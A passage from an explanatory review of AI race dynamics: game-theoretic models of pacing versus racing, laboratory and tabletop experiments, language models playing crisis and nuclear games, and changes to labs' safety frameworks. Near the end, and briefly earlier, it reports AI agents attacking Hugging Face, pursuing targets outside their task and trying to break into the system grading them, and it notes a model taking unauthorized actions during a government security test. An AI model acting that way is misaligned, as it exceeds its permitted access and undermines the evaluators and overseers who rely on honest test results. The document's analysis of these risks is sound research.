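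Whether each additional firm adds danger depends on the model. In Polborn's earlier model (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further entrants make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If that is right, a regulator should worry less about the number of companies than about whether the rules bind the least careful one.

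### Two firms and a safety line

In September 2026, shortly after Amodei's call for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether profit-seeking companies could slow to a safe speed without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which covers alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

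There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety line. Above the line, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the firm moves further past the line. A firm's progress raises its own profit at rate *a* and lowers its rival's at rate *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more if they advance together.

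The simplest case has a constant risk *h* of disaster per year whenever the leading firm is above the line. Both firms start on the line and discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both pace at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) with no danger, and the whole stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) times this year's profit. If both race, profits grow at the full *a* − *b*. But the chance of losing everything acts like extra discounting, so the stream is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*)). Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller:

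*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*) < *r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*), which simplifies to *h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The discount rate cancels, leaving a comparison between the danger that racing adds and the growth that pacing gives up. If safety advances at half of full speed and joint progress raises profits by 10% a year, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5% a year. If racing adds less danger than that, pacing can't last, because either firm can secure at least the joint-racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does.

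Above the cutoff both firms would prefer to pace, yet racing can still be an equilibrium. A firm slightly ahead of a rival who always races can avoid the risk *h* by slowing to *g*, but only until the rival catches up and crosses the line anyway. Meanwhile it gives up progress at rate 1 − *g*, and each unit of that progress would have raised its own profits by *a*. The rival's progress is the same either way, so *b* does not affect the choice, and slowing down unilaterally benefits the firm only if *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*. With *a* at 0.30, that threshold is 15% a year.

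Below 5% a year, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 5% and 15%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Above 15%, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not. The middle range is (1 − *g*)*b* wide, so it grows with the harm that each firm's progress does to its rival. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 2% and 6% if *g* is 0.8.

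*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a different game with the same pattern. Two developers who always play safe get 59 each. One who develops unsafely against a safe rival gets 121.6 if no disaster occurs, leaving the rival 5.4, and two unsafe developers get 68 each if no disaster occurs. When these are the only two strategies, unsafe development is the sole equilibrium if the chance of disaster is below 51.5%, and safe development is the sole equilibrium above 92.1%. Between those values, both are equilibria. These chances are for the whole game, so they can't be compared with the yearly figures, but the result shows that the three regions don't depend on one set of equations.

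Firms that are already far above the safety line are in a worse position, because their models stay dangerous during a pause and the firms give up growth while they wait. If the disaster risk is 10% a year and the discount rate is 15%, with the other numbers as before, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit to firms on the safety line, and racing is worth 6.7. But if the firms are above the line and safety would need more than about 3.2 years to catch up, both do better by racing on. This supports Harris's view that limits should come early. The firms in this model count only their own profits, and a government that counted lives would accept a longer wait.

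### What rivals can see

Pacing in the middle region depends on each firm's threat to race if the other speeds up. For the threat to work, firms have to notice when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between when a firm builds an AI model and when it deploys the model, which is when its rival finds out. A firm that speeds up gains an undetected lead during the delay and keeps it even after its rival responds.

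With the numbers above and a yearly disaster risk of 10%, pacing survives a delay of up to 5.8 years. If the risk is 6%, it survives only about one year, because the firms gain little from pacing and a modest secret lead is worth more to them. Below the 5% cutoff pacing fails whatever the delay, and above 15% it survives any delay. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside safety assessor with employee-like access to a company, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Armstrong and colleagues drew the opposite lesson about secrecy, from a model in which teams had no chance to respond to what they learned.

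This part makes the doubtful simplification that the hidden models are harmless until their makers deploy them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, so the delay before deployment can be dangerous as well as profitable.

Faster detection has a drawback if stopping is permanent. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, built a model around this exchange, in which a firm that stops can't restart. When risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and it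 is certain to end in disaster. Quick detection rules this out, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

If firms see each other's decisions immediately, both eventually stop, though rivalry can lead them to go further than a lone developer would. In one example, the yearly risk starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of *e*^0.4 (about 1.5) with each unit of progress, and the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units, while two active rivals would continue to about 3.5. Tristan Harris's list of harms lacked this comparison between development with and without a rival.

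### How strong each incentive is

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each incentive contributes to racing. It models three companies over the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, going at full speed makes this period last 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

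Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*q*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *q* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *k* = 0.075 and *q* = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month.

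| Reason to race | Size, % a month |
|---|---|
| Wanting profits sooner | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the other two companies' share of the hazard | 0.50 |
| Better odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

The result in the middle row arises because the companies share the risk. Each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so it requires three times the reduction before it will wait. If a common rule bound all three, the whole hazard would be counted and no company would gain a better chance at the prize, so a reduction of 0.25% a month would be enough. Under the best such rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

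The 7.5 rests on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their compute into research to improve their models. Gan solved for the strength of competition that would make them do this, so the figure shows how strong the contest would have to be if the rest of the model were right. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the total incentive falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. The contest then accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the shared-risk problem.

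The 69 months are also an extreme case. Under that rule, companies put only 0.06% of their compute into improving their models, which is close to a halt. Progress continues mainly because the total supply of compute doubles every six months. A rule that delayed the end of the period by no more than a year, the kind of limit advocates of pacing could plausibly get, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

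One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less. If it slows to 0.06%, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces the risk little. When every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they put more into capability research too, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow companies much, since the six that signed it in September 2026 agreed to controls and audits but not to a speed limit.

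If the companies published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma

Some economists model the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses security, so both race and cut alignment work to the minimum. This result follows from the formula, which has no term for catastrophe. The paper justifies leaving it out by treating domination by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. Forecasts of superintelligence as early as Christiano's are making that distinction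 harder to defend.

Even in a model that includes the catastrophe, the risk of it may deter nobody. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff but cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. Suppose someone will deploy a dangerous system whatever one state does, with the same chance *p* of a catastrophe that causes that state a loss of *C*. The state's expected loss from catastrophe is *pC* whether it deploys first and wins or deploys second and is defeated, so it does better to deploy first however large *C* is.

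The cancellation depends on *p* being the same in both cases. If a state's restraint would make its rival slow down, or give safety research more time, restraint lowers *p* and the size of *C* matters again. The United States and China, as the two leading states, could each change *p* a good deal, while a small company with many competitors has less reason to think it could.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model on other grounds. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that a state which races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, a state deciding whether to race should count its rival's response among the disadvantages.

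Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions made by advocates of racing and argue that these lead to the opposite policy. They wrote soon after a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve too suddenly for others to keep up and be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.

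If all this is true, a state that sees its rival nearing superintelligence faces a threat to its existence and has reason to attack first. A technology that can overpower a nuclear state can also overpower the state that built it if its makers lose control. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the people in charge of it more power than democratic institutions could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

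This is a good reply to anyone who justifies racing by the overwhelming power of superintelligence, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the winner would probably keep control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and if racing makes it only slightly more likely, racing may still seem worth the risk. They also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That may be hard, because in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence also sold chatbots to the public.

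### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a selfish state to pause. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe. The contest's unpredictability is *u*. When *u* is small, a state with a slight edge nearly always wins.

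Racing against a rival that pauses gives a state an edge of 0.15/*u*. If the two are otherwise evenly matched, pausing is the better reply to a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*u*))/2 − 1,

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With *W* = 1 and *u* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.777/2 − 1, or about 1.6. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing.

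| Evenly matched states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, *u* = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Less predictable contest (*W* = 1, *u* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7, *u* = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

If *C* is below the first figure in a row, both states race. If it is above the second, both pause. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. So in this model a moratorium can serve each state's interest even when the winner takes all, provided a catastrophe is somewhat worse than victory is good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put *C* above 1.6. Getting it to 8.9, where the states no longer need to trust each other, is harder.

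If one state has a large lead, it may do best to pause while its rival does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion, and it occurs in neither of the simple games. Suppose that *W* is 1, *u* is 0.1 and the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should pause once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and has little reason to risk a catastrophe. The state behind should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. This suggests that a bigger American lead would make a pause more attractive in Washington before it did so in Beijing.

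In the model, a pause removes the entire risk and one of the states still ends up with a safe superintelligence, which favours a moratorium. If pausing left a 10% risk, the same reasoning would raise the lowest threshold in the top row from 1.6 to 2.5. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show whether any government's *C* is above 1.6, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

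### Which assumptions decide the answer

In the models where rivals hold back, they do so mainly because they believe a disaster would harm all of them. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* protect each other only because one firm's disaster would ruin them all. A government that expected an accident to harm only the country that caused it would have less reason to restrain itself if it trusted its own engineers, and no reason to help a rival be careful.

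The models of pacing also assume that safety improves while firms hold back capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh fix the rate of safety progress at *g* whatever the firms do, and in Gan's model safety research continues through a pause. In 2023, Amodei objected to a pause on the grounds that researchers can learn little about alignment from weak models. If safety research needs increasingly capable models, slowing down also lowers *g*, which raises both cutoffs and makes racing easier to sustain.

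When firms learn quickly what their rivals are doing, they can also reward restraint and punish racing. Without that knowledge, a promise to pace is worth little in the middle region. A formula can't determine whether anyone can watch a frontier developer closely enough. The models also leave out most of what a state could do besides racing and waiting, such as threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres.

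Most of the detailed results are for two players. This is a fair simplification for the United States and China but a poor one for an industry with at least half a dozen serious developers. The upper limit that *Racing to Ruin* finds on how far firms go holds for any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. If they notice more slowly, a single firm that refuses to stop can give all the others reason to continue. States aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president who faces an election within four years may choose differently from a nation that plans for the long term.

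No model can supply the most important number, the probability of disaster. With a cutoff of 5% a year, the equations imply that pacing can last if the risk is 8% but not if it is 3%, and researchers' estimates differ by far more than that. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the mathematics doesn't determine which one people will choose. That depends on how they judge each other, which researchers can study by having people play such games in a laboratory.

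## Experiments with people and AI models in race situations

Laboratory experiments give some idea of which outcome people settle into when restraint and racing are both equilibria. Most of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two people play the same game and a random draw after each round decides whether they play another. Defecting (the equivalent of racing) brings an immediate gain, but the other player can retaliate in later rounds, so defecting should become less tempting as another round becomes more likely.

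*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. It estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with one fixed set of payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
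| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People who have played many games cooperate much more when they are likely to meet the same player again, but beginners cooperate only a little more. Governments and companies get no practice rounds of an AI race, so beginners may be the better guide to how they would behave. If a short lead in recursive self-improvement would settle the contest for good, the closest match is a game played only once, because the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate.

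The fear of cooperating alone also matters more than the basic theory predicts. The payoffs can be scaled so that each round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and each round of mutual defection 0. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, *l* the loss to someone who cooperates alone, and *c* the chance of another round. If one defection ends all cooperation, defecting brings 1 + *g* once, while steady cooperation brings 1/(1 − *c*) on average. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if *c* is at least *g*/(1 + *g*), regardless of *l*.

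Yet people do respond to *l*, the loss from cooperating when the other side cheats. Two treatments set *c* at 0.875, far above the minimum. In the opening round of the seventh game, 86% of people cooperated when *g*, the gain from cheating, and *l* were both one third, but only about a third did when *g* was one half and *l* was 3.5. Across all treatments, 49% cooperated in that round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 14% where it could not. So an AI agreement could be in both sides' interest and still fail because each fears being the only one to keep it. Detecting cheating quickly might help by limiting the honest side's loss, even if it didn't reduce the cheat's gain.

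These experiments were abstract games played for small sums. They are good evidence that cooperation is fragile, but no player had to decide how careful to be, so they provide little evidence about whether racing reduces safety.

### A danger line in an unknown place

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) added a catastrophe to a group contribution game. At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, the catastrophe cost each member €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. They did not know the study was about climate change.

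Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew where the line was bought enough chips. Ten of the 20 did not know how large the loss would be, only that it would be between €10 and €20, and all ten bought enough. Another 20 groups knew only that the line was between 100 and 200 chips, and they bought fewer than 80 on average. Sixteen were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it, and all four did.

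The incentives explain the collapse. When the line is at 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15. When the line could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gains 15 cents from the lower risk, plus the usual 5 cents. All ten players together gain €2. The group would do best to buy 200 chips, but each member does better by leaving the expensive ones to others, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

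This matters for AI because nobody knows at what level of capability a system becomes uncontrollable. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves because both know where the safety line is, but a real developer can tell itself that its next model probably won't cross it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, which suggests that it is more important for rivals to agree on which capabilities are dangerous than on how bad the result would be. However, the loss in the experiment only ranged from €10 to €20, and people disagree far more widely about how much damage AI could do.

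Players reliably kept their promises only when they knew where the line was. In that case, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the line was uncertain, players pledged about 16 chips each and bought about 8. This is a reason to be wary of voluntary pledges from AI developers, although the students contributed only once and could not react to each other as companies can.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later found that groups succeed when uncertainty about the tipping point is small and fail when it is large. Better tests of dangerous AI capabilities could therefore make cooperation easier as well as help engineers. Where the uncertainty can't be reduced enough, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs, for example with trade restrictions on countries that stay out of an agreement.

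### A laboratory AI race

Few experiments have presented the game to players as a technology race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, part-funded by the Future of Life Institute, 471 people signed up online and 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After at least five rounds, the company in the lead won a prize but could then lose its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

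The researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that each person's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held up. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This result needs to be replicated because the search that produced it wasn't planned in advance.

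The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. However, among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those in the lead tended to take more risks.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show what competition itself does to safety. The danger also fell only on the player who created it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. The closest laboratory support for premise 8 comes from older contest experiments, which the same paper reviews. People often take more risks when the winner takes all or when they are unlikely to win. But few of those contests resembled developing a technology.

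### Experts play out the race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies, compete to develop radically transformative AI. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included experts in the field, and four were for AI companies.

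The same events recurred. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams hacked each other to steal models and research secrets. One company signed a treaty not to advance the frontier until the safety work was finished, then secretly advanced it anyway. Governments usually reacted late, and the hasty deals they negotiated in the closing turns often broke down into cyberattacks or war. Sometimes the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The best outcomes came when players recognized the problem early, built trust and agreed on strict verification.

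Unlike in the laboratory games, knowledgeable people in this game trade safety against speed in a realistic setting. But the rules account for some of the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also gave each team its own victory conditions and usually rolled dice at the end to decide whether the AI was safe, even when everyone had kept to an agreement.

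The three lead facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results, partly from memory. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases. Many players already worried about AI risk, and one purpose of the game is to make people more aware of it. The players also had nothing at stake in real life. The game is useful for finding possibilities that the formal models leave out, such as theft or a pre-emptive attack, but it can't show how likely they are.

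### AI models as players

Language models can play thousands of such games cheaply. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations. GPT-5.1, one of the 15, wrote the situations from a catalogue of AI risks and gave each the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

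Each model played against a copy of itself. The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of all scenarios, but results varied widely across models and games.

| Share of best joint outcomes | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
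| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to textbook play, mostly defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. A high score may therefore reflect a general tendency to cooperate rather than an ability to respond well to the incentives.

The models' choices depended a good deal on how the games were described. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoff numbers to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst result for both sides. When they gave the models only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

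They also told the models about institutions that might help. A trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts raised mutual disasters from 6% to 38%, as models that read that the other side would give way often pressed ahead. These results show how models respond to a description of a mediator, but a real one would first have to win both sides' trust.

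Models escalated more in a longer game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises lasting 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

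Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A deadline resembles a race in which one side expects to lose for good. However, Payne's games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, which may explain part of the change. Three times a model's move led to all-out nuclear war, but only once deliberately. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the game's random accident rule turned it into all-out war.

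### When governments ask a model for advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models could still influence those decisions by drafting the assessments and options that officials read. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, using 151 expert-written scenarios. They asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options and repeated every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

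In a crisis, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. They recommended using them less than 2% of the time. Payne's results differ greatly, partly because Payne counted whole games. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's 64%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models had an opponent to beat, while those in the benchmark answered a single question. Neither study gave the same task to human experts, but Payne cites an earlier simulation of a crisis between the United States and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

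The models' inconsistency may worry a government as much as their aggression. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. Two officials who each asked the same question once could therefore get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear war. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, since Gemini, the most consistent model in a crisis, also recommended nuclear use most often.

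Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising some countries than others, averaging 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sound strategy, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points. An adviser who believes the country is in a race for survival could therefore get more aggressive advice by putting that belief in the question.

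These studies test how models handle conflict and cooperation between states, not whether racing makes AI developers careless. They also use models older than GPT-6, and newer ones may behave differently. A more lasting lesson is that a model's answer can depend on the choices it is given. On arms control, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time when the only choices were to cooperate or not. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let all eight models answer "none of the above" and propose something else. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

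## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

An AI company that slows down can lose customers, investors and researchers, whereas players in a laboratory game risk a few euros. Since 2023 the companies have written down much of what they promise to do about dangerous models, so outsiders can see what changes when a company rewrites its safety framework. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do.

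### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI writes that if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In late May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

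The clause makes some sense for misuse. A terrorist who can get help from a poorly protected model doesn't need to get past the safeguards on a well-protected one, so OpenAI's extra safeguards would stop few attackers. The same reasoning fails for loss of control, because each developer's model adds its own danger. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 10.9%, even if the other changes nothing. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent it from relaxing safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

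Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The clause limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall, since they have to stay above those of the rival it is responding to. But if a single developer has no such rule, OpenAI could lower its standards to just above that developer's, much as the most reckless player sets the limits in Polborn's model. The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

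Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It had made that promise in September 2023, when it became the first company to publish a framework of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now distinguishes what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not do alone. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

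The old promise had never been quite unconditional. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI, the first version, in 2023, already had an escape clause, but it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The next version, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. But Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

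The 2026 policy sets out three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its rivals. A "highly capable" model here means roughly one that could automate AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has a significant lead |
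| All that have one, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

This table leaves out the most likely situation in a race, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Its two promises to delay also apply only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, so it may carry on when it is unsure. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a non-binding statement of intent to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

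The timing of the change invites suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its next threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later the new policy removed that obligation and replaced the threshold with a higher one. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models without waiting for them to cross the original threshold. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports that cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and it kept existing safeguards.

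Anthropic's explanation that competition forced the change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is believable, partly because the change damaged trust in the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described it as abandoning a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Still, blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a promise was too hard to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that nobody can yet achieve the highest standard of security against theft. A company without rivals would have faced the same obstacle, but it could have waited for better security without falling behind.

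Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

### Months of testing, then days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine o3, its newest model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Musk's xAI, and that testing had become less thorough (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called the new schedule "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

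The report is valuable because these sources described motive as well as conduct, though they spoke anonymously. There is also an innocent explanation for part of the change. OpenAI was releasing models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a growing set of automated tests to keep up. A few days may be enough to check a small improvement to a model that experts have already examined at length. The reports that testers had fewer resources are harder to explain this way.

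In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. Without that explanation, the change could misleadingly suggest that Anthropic had become less careful.

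### The incidents of 2026

In their attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

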